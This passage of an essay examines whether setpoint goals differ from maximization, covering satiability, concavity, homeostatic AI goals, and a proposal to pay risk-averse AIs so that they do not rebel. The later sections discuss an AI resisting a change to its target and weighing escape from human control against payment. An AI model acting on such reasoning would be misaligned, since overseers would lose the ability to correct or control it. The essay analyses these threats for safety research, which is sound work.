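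Armstrong replied that such agents are already maximizers. Another reader had shown how to restate a minimum requirement as a maximization. The agent maximizes the expected value of a new utility V, which is 1 when the original utility U exceeds the required level u and 0 otherwise. Armstrong agreed that his own version of a satisficer tends to become a maximizer while his critic's version begins as one, and thought the remaining disagreement was about words. The two settled on calling the critic's agent a "maximiser with cutoff", a special case of a maximizer with bounded utility.

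But the word "maximizer" covers agents with different goals. Armstrong's satisficer may turn into an agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent with the cutoff is a maximizer only in the sense that it chooses the option with the highest score, and paperclips beyond the ninth never raise its score. Inferring that every satisficer is as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer, because every satisficer is or becomes a maximizer, requires using the word in both senses.

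The agent with the cutoff could still do harm in other ways. The table shows that it wouldn't settle for a 90% chance of ten paperclips, so it might keep checking its work. This leaves open whether a finite target ever leaves an agent with nothing more to gain. A commenter on Armstrong's post also worried that the easiest way to reach a target is often to build a second machine that gathers resources without limit. Once nine paperclips exist, the first agent gains nothing by stopping the second machine. A setpoint agent would gain by stopping it, because the extra paperclips would lower its score.

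By 2015 Armstrong himself thought that the deeper problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. A rule that accepts any good-enough option doesn't determine which one the agent will take, and one of those options may be to become a maximizer. The section on the fifth view covers how to build an agent whose method of choosing among them is safe.

### If everything is a maximizer

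Any agent can be restated as a maximizer, just as a satisficer can. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a general recipe. It starts from the agent's policy, meaning the action the agent would take after any history h. U(h, a) is then defined as 1 if the agent would take action a after h, and as 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and any agent that acts differently scores less, so the agent maximizes U.

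A broken thermostat that runs the heating only on Tuesdays perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every hour of heating on a Tuesday and every hour without heating on any other day. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to all objects, since each maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does. A stone on a hillside, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to lying there.

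This is a serious problem for the view that no difference remains. If "it is a maximizer" is true of a working thermostat, a broken one, a paperclip machine and a stone, we can't use it to predict what any of them will do next. From "it maximizes −|x − 20|", we can predict that a heating system will switch on when an open window in January cools the room below 20 degrees, and switch off when the room returns to 20. This second description would be false of the broken thermostat. All of its predictive content comes from the function, including where the peak is and how the score falls on either side.

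The theorem is useful because it lets us describe many preferences briefly. Ten temperatures form 45 pairs, but ten numbers, one for each temperature, can replace the 45 separate comparisons. The same numbers also determine the agent's choice between any two of the infinitely many gambles on those temperatures. This works equally well for an agent that likes 20 degrees best and for one that always prefers a hotter room.

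The theorem starts from preferences and derives the utility function from them, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with taking utility as basic. In this sense, saying that an agent "maximizes expected utility" means that its preferences are consistent. It doesn't imply that the agent is trying to get as much as it can of some substance called utility, which is what people who find the word "maximizer" alarming usually have in mind.

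Shah applies this to a common argument about AI. It holds that a very capable system will make no consistency mistakes that humans could notice, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer, and that such maximizers are dangerous. Shah thinks the danger comes from systems that pursue goals or explicitly maximize reward, and that consistency alone doesn't make a system one of these. He adds that in a world without chance, most of the theorem's conditions don't apply, and the agent only has to rank outcomes transitively. An observer who sees only which history the agent chose can always construct such a ranking by putting that history at the top.

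### Saving the argument from triviality

Restricting what counts as an outcome can restore some content. According to Ngo, if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a moment, each with a fixed value, a traveller who pays to go in a circle is inconsistent, since staying in San Francisco would have been cheaper. But if outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may simply prefer histories that include a round trip, and no behaviour is ever inconsistent. The rewrite is closer to the first, more informative definition because it gives each moment a score that depends only on the temperature. It therefore rules out paying to cool a room from 20 degrees to 15 and then paying to warm it up again.

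Ngo found no theorem that requires an agent to care about snapshots, however, and some sensible goals depend on history. An author might want a book to have at least one reader every year for a thousand years. No snapshot contains enough information to settle whether this has happened, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Snapshots also never quite repeat. Even after a circular journey, the traveller returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip. We can call the traveller inconsistent only if we decide that these changes don't matter, and the theorem gives no basis for that decision. Ngo later noted that he had lost confidence in the usefulness of his two definitions, though he still broadly stood by the argument.

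Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that this makes consistency too easy. A creature whose own preferences conflict is inconsistent and fails by its own standards, even if an onlooker can describe its random twitching as maximizing a preference for exactly those twitches. Grace therefore thinks agents face real pressure to become more goal-directed.

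Training can create a similar pressure. A developer who grades agents on their results will weed out those that travel in circles, even if an onlooker might say that those agents prefer histories with circles in them. This pressure is a better reason than the theorem to expect capable AI systems to pursue outcomes.

Neither pressure to become more consistent nor selection by a developer favours open-ended goals over setpoints. If an agent that wants a room at 20 degrees becomes more consistent, it will want 20 degrees more consistently. A developer who grades it on how close the room is to 20 degrees will select for the same goal. Concluding that the agent ends up wanting something without limit requires a further premise about which goals the training rewards or which goals the agent had to begin with.

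### The same move in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a version of this debate. Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, seems opposed to theories with absolute rules, such as a rule against lying even to prevent other people's lies. If lies are bad and we only count them, one lie that prevents two is an improvement. But we can restate the rule as a maximization by letting the value of an outcome depend on who is acting and when. Suppose a lie I tell now counts as −10 and every other lie counts as −1. Lying to prevent two lies then scores −10, while telling the truth scores −2, so the theory that maximizes this value forbids the lie.

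Philosophers call restating a moral theory as maximization "consequentializing" it, and this works for almost any theory of right action. One exception is a theory that allows true dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Among a finite number of acts, at least one always scores highest, so a maximizing theory always permits at least one act.

The restated rule still forbids the lie that simply minimizing the number of lies would favor. People who disagreed about lying before the restatement still disagree just as much, though they can now describe the dispute as one about which value to maximize. Similarly, writing the thermostat's and the paperclip machine's goals as utility functions puts them in a common notation, but the two functions still assign different values to the thousandth paperclip.

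Ethics also has a debate about settling for less. In 1984 Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if its consequences are good enough, even when a better act is available. Philip Pettit replied that this is hard to make sense of when the agent has both options in view. It may be reasonable for someone selling a house to take the first acceptable offer, because waiting for a higher one takes time and may fail. But if two offers are on the table and one is better in every way that matters to the seller, it is hard to see what reason there could be to take the other.

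Pettit's challenge applies to Sally, who would accept nine paperclips even though she ranks ten higher. It doesn't apply to a thermostat that leaves a room at 20 degrees, because no other temperature scores higher under its goal.

Chappell (2017) considers a sharper version of the problem, in which a moral theory that requires only a good enough outcome seems to permit people to go out of their way to prevent a better one. Suppose rescuing nine people out of ten is good enough, and all ten will be safe if a bystander does nothing. The theory would allow the bystander to stop the tenth rescue for no reason. Chappell calls this absurd and contrary to the reason for adopting the theory, which was to keep morality from demanding too much. He proposes limiting how much willpower morality can demand of a person instead of how good the outcome must be. Within that limit, people must still do the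 most good they can, so the bystander may not interfere.

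## The view that satiability is what remains

The thermostat escapes Pettit's challenge because its goal has a best outcome that it can reach. An open-ended goal has no best outcome, and on the second view this is the difference that remains after a setpoint goal is restated as maximization.

### The proof

The rewrite could erase this difference only if relabelling the scores could turn one goal into the other. Take a goal of having exactly nine paperclips, with the score −|x − 9|, and a goal of having as many as possible, with the score x. Two lines prove that no strictly increasing transformation f turns the first into the second:

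- The first goal gives 9 paperclips a score of 0 and 10 a score of −1. Since f(0) > f(−1), the transformed score still ranks 9 above 10.
- The score x ranks 10 above 9, so the transformed score cannot be x.

Even a drastic change to the scores can preserve each goal's ranking of outcomes. *Lecture 8*, from a University of Wisconsin course on consumer theory, states that if u represents someone's preferences, so does 5u³ − 15u² + 15u − 5. This function changes the first goal's scores for 9 and 10 paperclips from 0 and −1 to −5 and −40, and the second goal's scores from 9 and 10 to 2,560 and 3,645.

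The same reasoning works for any goal. The transformation doesn't change whether an outcome x\* is best or whether every outcome has a better one. Having a best outcome therefore depends only on the ranking, not on the numbers we attach to it. But the transformation can add or remove a ceiling on utility. The functions n/(n + 1) and n are strictly increasing transformations of each other, and only the first has a ceiling. An agent that always knows what its options will bring makes the same choices with either function.

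The thermostat's goal can still be fully met after it is restated as maximizing closeness to 20 degrees, though the new wording can make it sound open-ended. The highest possible score is zero, and a room at 20 degrees reaches it.

### Peaks, plateaus and unreached ceilings

An agent with nine paperclips might have "enough" because a tenth would lower its score, or only because a tenth would leave its score unchanged. The score peaks at nine in the first case and levels off there in the second. Both goals are satiable, but a goal with the score x/(x + 1), where x is the number of paperclips, is not, because each additional paperclip still raises the score, though by less than the one before.

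| Goal | Score for 8 | Score for 9 | Score for 10 | Score for 1,000 | Response to a free tenth paperclip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak: minus the distance from 9 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −991 | Refuses it |
| Plateau: min(x, 9) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Indifferent |
| Unreached ceiling: x/(x + 1) | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.999 | Takes it |
| No ceiling: x | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1,000 | Takes it |

If a visitor leaves a tenth paperclip on the bench, an agent whose utility peaks at nine has a reason to remove it. The excess hardly matters if removal takes no effort, because the agent can throw the extra paperclip away and have nine again. It matters more when the excess is hard to remove, as with heat in a sealed room or water in the body.

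The plateau leaves the agent's behaviour undetermined, because taking the tenth paperclip scores the same as leaving it. A slight penalty for effort would make the agent stop at nine, while a slight reward for each paperclip would make it continue forever. The peak is less sensitive to such small changes. With a bonus of 0.001 per paperclip, the agent with the peak still stops at nine, because the tenth would add 0.001 to its score and subtract 1.

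The agent whose score approaches a ceiling without reaching it gains only about 0.009 from the tenth paperclip and about a millionth from the thousandth, but it takes every one if doing so requires no effort. If the effort of getting each paperclip subtracts 0.001 from its score, it stops at 31, because the thirty-second would add slightly less than 0.001. The same deduction would never stop the agent whose score is x. A goal with no best outcome can therefore acquire one when effort counts against the score, but the stopping point depends on the size of the deduction. If the deduction fell to a millionth per paperclip, the agent would continue to 999.

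### Bliss points and non-satiation

Economists routinely restate a setpoint goal as maximization. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) includes among its standard examples for students a consumer who has an ideal bundle of two goods, which economists call a bliss point, and who prefers bundles closer to it. If distance is the sum of the gaps between the actual and ideal amounts of each good, the utility function is −(|x₁ − x₁\*| + |x₂ − x₂\*|). Someone whose ideal day includes three coffees and two pastries would give four coffees and two pastries a score of −1, and three coffees without pastries a score of −2.

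Osborne and Rubinstein write the preference for an ideal bundle as a utility function, but they still put it in a separate class. They call preferences monotone if a bundle with at least as much of each good is never worse and a bundle with more of both goods is always better. Of their six examples, the ideal bundle is the only one they list as failing this test outright.

A weaker condition, local non-satiation, comes closer to what the second view needs. According to *Lecture 8*, preferences are locally non-satiated if every bundle has a strictly better one arbitrarily close to it. Equivalently, the utility function has no local maximum (a point that scores at least as high as everything near it), which rules out both peaks and plateaus. The definition assumes that goods can be divided finely, so it suits metres of wire better than whole paperclips.

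The condition interests economists because it is the weakest assumption that guarantees consumers will spend their whole budget. Suppose wire costs $1 a metre and two agents have $20 each. One wants as much wire as possible, so it spends all $20. The other has a bliss point of 9 metres, so it spends $9 and has no use for the remaining $11. Much of the fear of a paperclip maximizer is that, like the first agent, it would use everything it could get control of.

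The lecture notes add that without local non-satiation the theory of rational choice rules out nothing, since a person might be indifferent among all options and so do anything. The stone on the hillside raised the same problem. But the problem comes from allowing total indifference, and an agent with a particular bliss point is not indifferent among all options. If its peak is at 9 metres and it has $20 to spend, it will buy 9 metres, and any other purchase would refute the claim that it has that goal.

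Failing local non-satiation doesn't make a goal satiable, however. Someone might prefer 9 metres of wire to 8 or 10, because 9 is right for mending a fence, and still prefer 1,000 metres to 9, because 1,000 would be enough to open a shop, and the larger the shop the better. A score representing these preferences has a local peak at 9 but no maximum. An agent with such a goal would appear satisfied in any test that offered it only small amounts. To establish that a goal is satiable, one has to know that no outcome scores higher than the target, including outcomes the agent hasn't been offered.

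The word "bliss" can also obscure whether an agent reaches a ceiling or only approaches it. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and used "Bliss" for the highest rate of enjoyment that it could obtain from its wealth. He allowed that a finite amount of capital might provide that rate, leaving the nation no use for more, or that enjoyment might keep rising towards a limit that no amount of capital reaches.

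Ramsey refused on ethical grounds to value future enjoyment less than present enjoyment, and his nation lasts forever, so its total enjoyment can be infinite. He therefore looked for the plan that minimizes the total shortfall from Bliss over all time. This rewrite goes in the opposite direction, from maximizing enjoyment to closing the gap to a target. It works equally well for both possibilities, but only in the first is there an amount of capital at which the nation should stop saving.

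### The case for homeostatic goals

Pihlakas's argument for giving AI systems homeostatic goals depends heavily on satiability. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), he argues that with biological needs, excess harms the objective the agent is pursuing. Too much food is bad for nutrition as well as for the food budget. He therefore objects to the usual description of what goes wrong when an AI pursues one thing too hard, which is that other things suffer. He considers active avoidance of "too much" significantly stricter than mild optimisation, a family of proposals for AI systems that do not push their goals as far as they can.

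This part of the argument requires an objective that peaks at the setpoint. If the objective plateaus there instead, a surplus doesn't lower its value, so an agent would avoid a surplus only if it interfered with something else the agent values.

Pihlakas expects an agent that can rest at its targets to do less damage when it makes mistakes. If it accidentally did serious harm to one person, it would be less likely to harm whole nations. A plateau is enough to leave the agent with no reason to continue, and a peak also gives it a reason to stop making paperclips, though it can still do anything that doesn't change the count. Whether the agent has finished after its hundredth paperclip also depends on how sure it is of the count, which is the subject of a later dispute.

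He also argues that extremes lose their appeal because each objective has limited stakes. This too needs only a plateau. If 100 paperclips are enough, a million are worth no more, so the agent gains nothing by building factories to make them. If the score instead peaks at 100, making a million is far worse than making none. With the squared distances that Pihlakas suggests, making none scores −10,000 and making a million scores about minus a trillion. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a preprint that tests whether boundedness protects a reward from exploitation, also says that bounded goals are proposed because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

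Other benefits that Pihlakas hopes for need more than satiability. He wants an agent with several needs to attend to the one furthest from its target, because eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. A score that peaks at the targets is not enough to ensure this. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. If its score is minus the sum of the gaps, a unit of either adds 1. If the gaps are squared before they are summed, the next unit of water adds 19, while the unit of food still adds 1. The preference for balance comes from the curvature of the score, which is the subject of the third view.

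Accepting new instructions is harder still. An agent that has made its 100 paperclips loses nothing if someone switches it off, provided the paperclips stay where they are. But suppose the operator wants to raise the target to 200. If the agent's present score is minus the distance from 100, it can foresee that the change will lead to 200 paperclips, which it scores at −100, so it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent with a plateau from 100 upwards has no such reason, because it scores 200 paperclips as highly as 100. The peak that makes an agent averse to excess can therefore make it less willing to accept a higher target. Pihlakas proposes designing the agent to assume that its targets may change. That may work, but it adds something to the goal that neither a peak nor a plateau provides.

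Even one open-ended objective could also undo all of these benefits. As the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, the combination of a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable. Pihlakas accepts that some objectives, such as accumulating money, may have no natural limit, and thinks diminishing returns could keep them in balance with the rest. He thinks safety constraints need limits too, because an AI with an excessively strong one might devote the resources of the universe to verifying that it was completely safe.

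### How far away is enough?

The target of 10⁵⁰ paperclips in the previous section is a difficulty for the second view. The proof above applies to that goal, but an agent limited to a single galaxy would behave the same way with that goal as with an open-ended one. A sceptic can therefore object that a target matters little until we compare it with what the agent can achieve.

The reply depends on what "reachable" means. If a goal is satiable whenever it has a best conceivable outcome, then the target of 10⁵⁰ qualifies, and a satiable goal need not restrain the agent. If a goal is satiable whenever one of the outcomes the agent can actually bring about is at least as good as all the others, then a paperclip maximizer with wire for only 100 paperclips qualifies, because 100 is the best it can do, even though it would still want more wire.

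Combining the two conditions gives the right answer in both cases. An agent is satisfied when it can bring about the best conceivable outcome. A machine with a target of 100 paperclips and plenty of wire meets this test. With a target of 10⁵⁰, it fails because it cannot make that many. The maximizer fails in every workshop because it has no best conceivable outcome.

The sceptic is therefore right that nobody can tell from a utility function alone whether an agent will ever be satisfied. But the goals still differ, and the difference appears as the agent's means grow. The two buyers of wire would behave identically with budgets of up to $9 each, but differently with any larger budget.

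A satiable goal can be very demanding until the agent reaches its target. In Ramsey's example, a family's rate of enjoyment is 3 on £200 a year, 5 on £500, and 8 on £5,000. He calls 8, the highest rate the family can reach, Bliss. His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the shortfall from Bliss. If a family with £500 spends £200, its shortfall is 8 minus 3, or 5, and an extra pound is worth about 1/60, so it should save the remaining £300, which is 60% of its income. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

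Pihlakas recognizes the same danger in his own proposal. A homeostatic objective that the agent cannot achieve would always be furthest from its target, so the agent would give it all of its attention. He calls such an objective a sort of "negative utility monster" and thinks the agent would have to abandon it, much as doctors in an emergency must decide whom they cannot treat.

Targets can also be out of reach because they conflict, even when each is modest. Suppose one person wants a room at 19 degrees and another wants it at 22, and a heating system's score is minus the sum of the two gaps. Every temperature from 19 to 22 scores −3, and every other temperature scores lower. The system could satisfy either person alone. It would need a partition and a second heater to satisfy both and bring the score to zero, so more money would still help.

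## The view that concavity is what remains

Two agents can want the same outcome but differ in what they would risk to get it. On the third view, this is the difference that matters, and it depends on how much each further unit adds to an agent's utility. A utility function is concave if each further unit adds no more than the last, and strictly concave if each adds less. With a strictly concave function, losing a given amount lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it, so the agent refuses fair gambles. If it has several aims, it also tends to keep them in balance, because the next unit adds most where the agent has least. Such an agent might want paperclips without limit and still refuse to stake the ones it has on a small chance of getting a galaxy full of them.

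### One target, three attitudes to risk

Suppose an agent's target is nine paperclips, and someone offers it either five for certain or an even chance of one or nine. Both options average five. Three scores that peak at nine and rank every number of paperclips in the same order lead to three different answers.

If the score is minus the distance from nine, the certain five scores −4. The gamble averages −8 and 0, which is also −4, so the agent is indifferent. If the score is minus the squared distance, the certain five scores −16 and the gamble −32, so the agent takes the five. If the score is minus the square root of the distance, the certain five scores −2 and the gamble about −1.41, so the agent gambles. With the square root, the last step toward nine adds the most, so the agent will take risks to complete it. Going from eight paperclips to nine adds 1, while going from one to two adds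 only about 0.18.

All three agents are cautious once they can have nine paperclips for certain, because no gamble can beat the best outcome. A target therefore produces some risk aversion at the target, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do before reaching it.

The table adds five other scores, where x is the number of paperclips.

| Score | Reachable best outcome | Ceiling | Concave | Penalty for excess | Five for certain, or an even chance of one or nine |
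|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | No | No | Yes, but not strictly | No | Indifferent |
| log x | No | No | Strictly | No | Takes the five |
| 1 − e⁻ˣ | No | Yes, at 1 | Strictly | No | Takes the five |
| min(x, 9) | Yes | Yes, at 9 | Yes, but not strictly | No | Indifferent |
| 1 if x ≥ 9, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes, at 1 | No | No | Gambles |
| Minus the distance from 9 | Yes | Yes, at 0 | Yes, but not strictly | Yes | Indifferent |
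| Minus the squared distance from 9 | Yes | Yes, at 0 | Strictly | Yes | Takes the five |
| Minus the square root of the distance from 9 | Yes | Yes, at 0 | No | Yes | Gambles |

Satiability and concavity can each occur without the other. An agent that scores log x for x paperclips always wants more, but it is careful with what it has. An agent that scores 1 for nine or more paperclips and 0 for fewer is satisfied at nine but reckless below that. It would give up eight certain paperclips for a 1% chance of nine and a 99% chance of none. An animal that will starve overnight unless it finds nine units of food is in roughly this position.

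Concavity also has no effect when agents know the exact outcome of each option. Agents that score x, log x and 1 − e⁻ˣ then make identical choices, and all three will accept any number of free paperclips. The curve affects behaviour only when getting more involves taking a risk or giving up something else the agent values. This limits how much safety the third view can offer, even in its most detailed application to AI.

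### How a convex drive makes an animal cautious

Keramati and Gutkin say their theory of homeostatic reward explains risk aversion, among other behaviours. In the theory, the reward for a meal is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The drive before the meal is fixed, so only the drive after it varies with the size of the meal. If the drive is convex, meaning that each further unit of deviation from the setpoint adds more to it than the last, then subtracting it makes the reward concave.

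For example, suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and its drive equals the square of the gap. A guaranteed meal of 2 units lowers the drive from 16 to 4, for a reward of 12. An even chance of 4 units or nothing has an expected reward of 8, half of 16, so the animal prefers the guaranteed meal. If the drive equaled the gap itself, both options would have an expected reward of 2.

The convexity comes from the exponents that Keramati and Gutkin chose for the drive. Their theorem about reward and stability holds for any exponents, including ones that would make a hungry animal risk-seeking, so regulation around a setpoint does not by itself imply caution. Yoshida and colleagues likewise derive risk aversion from a particular choice of exponents. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have set the exponents, and that it would favour caution because a severe deviation can kill even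 if it is unlikely.

They also simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments. Both supplied as much energy on average as the agent used, but the supply varied more in one, and the agent learned to prefer the steadier one. This is weak evidence about the shape of the drive, because the agent started at its setpoint, where a fluctuation in either direction can only raise the drive. An agent that started hungry would be a better test.

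Together, concavity and the penalty for excess make the reward rise with meal size up to a peak and then fall. For the animal that is 4 units short, the reward is 16 for a meal of 4 units, 15 for a meal of 5, 0 for a meal of 8, and −9 for a meal of 9. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this with earlier models, in which reward is proportional to meal size, however large the meal. They propose looking for the rise and fall in slightly deprived animals.

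The model only partly fits human attitudes to risk. With the squared drive, losing a unit gives the animal a reward of −9 while gaining one gives a reward of 7, which matches the common finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Yoshida and colleagues cite this as agreeing with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under risk. But in prospect theory, people also often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and the animal would not. A certain loss of 1 unit has a reward of −9, while an even chance of losing 2 or nothing has an expected reward of −10. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their drive function does not capture this asymmetry between gains and losses.

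### Keeping several aims in balance

The other benefit of concavity is that it can keep an agent with more than one aim from neglecting one because effort on another is slightly more productive. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two aims and simply adds up the results. If effort on the first aim is 1% more productive, the best plan is to put all ten units into it, for a total of 10.1. If the agent instead adds ln(1 + result) for each aim, where ln is the natural logarithm, this plan scores about 2.4 and an even split scores about 3.6.

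In Keramati and Gutkin's drive function, one unmet need can also reduce the value of meeting another. With exponents of n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 1 unit short of food and not thirsty gets a reward of 1 for eating that unit. If it is also 3 units short of water, the reward for the same food is only about 0.055. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

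Pihlakas wants AI systems to combine two kinds of concave score. Needs that an agent has to meet continually get a score that peaks within a target range and falls on either side. Objectives that are useful for other ends, such as money, get a score that always rises but by less and less, because an agent can sensibly stockpile them. The combined goal is insatiable, as is any goal with an insatiable part, so the curvature is what keeps the agent from pursuing money at the expense of everything else.

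The restraint can be very strong. Suppose an agent's penalty for missing a target is the squared distance, and its score for money is ln(1 + money). If it is 5 units from its target, the penalty is 25, and it would need about 72 billion units of money to make up for that. It would also be willing to spend a stockpile of that size to close the gap. That is reasonable if the need is vital, but dangerous if a designer has set the target in the wrong place.

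In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested several curves in small grid worlds. In one world, an agent had to deliver two bottles. It could carry both at once, but then it might drop and break one, which brought a penalty. In the others, it could take a shortcut by pushing a box into a corner where the box would get stuck, or by leaving a door open. In each world, the agent received one reward for completing the task and another for avoiding damage, applied a curve to each, and added the results.

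The most reliable curve during training was ln(1 + x) for gains and 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses, which has no ceiling and penalizes large losses severely. In the world with breakable bottles, it scored 5.57 on a combined measure of performance and damage, against 2.55 for an existing method that prioritizes keeping damage below a threshold. The two scored similarly in the other worlds, and all the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the penalties for damage by 100, the curve scored −4.33 in the bottle world, against −0.21 for the threshold method.

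Using 1 − e⁻ˣ for gains as well as losses put a ceiling on the rewards, which worked badly when the task rewards were large. After Smith and colleagues multiplied those rewards by 100, the agent scored −16.27 with breakable bottles, while the logarithmic version scored 5.38. The curve is almost flat near its ceiling, so large rewards of different sizes come out nearly equal. The experiments did not include an agent that simply added its rewards, so they can't show how much better a curve is than no curve.

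These agents also show that an agent can balance its objectives without being averse to risk within each one. Smith and colleagues applied the curve to each objective's expected value rather than to each possible outcome. For a single objective, a certain five and an even chance of one or nine both have an expected value of five, so the curve gives them the same score. Armstrong's satisficer was indifferent to risk in the same way, since it averaged before it capped. To make an agent averse to risk, the designer has to apply the curve to each outcome before averaging.

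### Paying a risk-averse AI not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, bases a safety proposal on concavity. It recommends that AI companies train their systems to be averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power. The proposal is meant to help if an AI turns out to have goals its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. Such an AI has little to lose by trying to escape human control, because its developers will shut it down or modify it if they discover its goal. The paper suggests paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money largely as it likes, so that it has something to lose.

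An AI that values each extra dollar equally would need an enormous payment to cooperate. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, it will cooperate only for a guaranteed payment of more than half the universe. If it also thinks humans are only 51% likely to keep their promise, the offer must exceed 98% of the universe.

Forethought's illustrative AI instead has the utility function

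u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Its utility is 0 with nothing, 0.63 with $100 and 0.98 with $394, and it approaches 1 without ever reaching it. It would take $40 for certain, worth 0.330, over an even chance of $100 or nothing, worth 0.316.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that failure would leave it with nothing. Success is worth almost exactly 1, however vast the prize, so rebelling is worth 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects a 51% chance of receiving a payment of x dollars and a 49% chance of receiving nothing. It therefore prefers to cooperate if

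0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must exceed 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Forethought rounds the offer up to $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that sum is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The general formula is

x > (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)),

where p is the chance of payment if the AI cooperates, q is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and α is the number in the exponent, which measures how averse to risk the AI is. Forethought also considers a much less cautious AI with an α of 0.000001. For small sums it is close to neutral about risk, and is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. The payment needed to deter it is 10,000 times larger, at about $3.9 million, or a wage of about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could still be a good bargain for the labour of a superintelligent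 system.

| Chance of payment, p | Chance of successful rebellion, q | Offer needed if α = 0.01 | Offer needed if α = 0.000001 | Offer needed if neutral about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $0.81 million | 56% of the universe |
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million | 98% of the universe |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.60 million | 99% of the universe |
| 99% | 99% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

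Neither AI has a satiable goal. Either would accept another dollar at any level of wealth, and would choose the universe over its payment if it could have either for certain. The proposal therefore differs from buying off an AI by fully satisfying a want that costs little. The payment leaves the AI wanting more, but makes it unattractive to risk trying to take more. Forethought acknowledges that it might be better to build AIs that don't care about acquiring resources, but expects this to be very difficult, because resources help with almost any goal and training tasks often reward acquiring them.

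### Why this particular curve

A logarithm is also strictly concave, but it would not keep the payments small. Suppose the AI's utility is ln(1 + w) and a rebellion has an even chance of winning resources worth 10³⁰ dollars. A guaranteed payment would have to be about 10¹⁵ dollars to compete. Because the logarithm has no ceiling, a large enough prize can justify a gamble with any chance of success, however small. With 1 − e^(−αw), the size of the prize hardly matters once the AI is close to the ceiling. So the ceiling in Forethought's proposal accounts for part of the effect that the third view attributes to concavity.

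A logarithmic agent also becomes bolder as it gets richer. With $100, an agent whose utility is ln w refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $99, because losing would leave it with $1. With a million dollars, it accepts. Forethought's AI makes the same choice at every level of wealth. If it already has w₀ and gains x, its utility is

1 − e^(−αw₀) × e^(−αx) = (1 − k) + k × u(x), where k = e^(−αw₀).

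This multiplies u(x) by a positive number and adds a constant, which leaves every preference between gambles unchanged. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion, and it means that paying the AI doesn't make it more willing to rebel.

Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. If its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, it cooperates. Once α exceeds about 0.07, it steals, because $10 already gives it about half the maximum utility it can get. An extremely risk-averse agent can therefore lack grand ambitions and still keep stealing small amounts.

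Forethought argues that a concave utility function doesn't imply that the AI will stop working hard once it has some money. The eleventh dollar adds more utility than the thousand-and-first, but this only describes the AI's preferences between gambles. For example, the AI prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. The function doesn't determine how much effort the AI will make for a dollar. People often work less for the same sum when they are rich because they find effort unpleasant, and Forethought thinks training could avoid giving AIs this dislike of effort.

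This AI is an expected utility maximizer, even though its preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe may seem irrational. It satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so nobody can exploit its preferences through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. If it dislikes each of a series of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole series, so repeating the gamble would not change its mind. Forethought infers that a sophisticated AI would have no obvious reason to abandon these preferences on reflection.

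### When caution isn't enough

The proposal depends on the AI believing that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it doesn't believe this, no offer works, as the last row of the table indicates. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be almost certain of success and would then rebel. Risk aversion doesn't affect a choice between certain outcomes, so an AI that faces no risk will take the larger of two prizes whatever the shape of its curve.

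Forethought answers that less powerful AIs will probably come first, including earlier versions of the same AI in training. They will have more reason to doubt their chances, since an apparent opportunity to escape might be a test. Humans could pay them to reveal their true goals and to help make later systems safe. This is a reasonable use for a temporary safeguard, but concavity then gives humans time and help without removing the danger from the most capable systems.

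Another difficulty is that the curve is bounded above but not below. Forethought considers an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million, while no outcome has a utility above 1. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of endless blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

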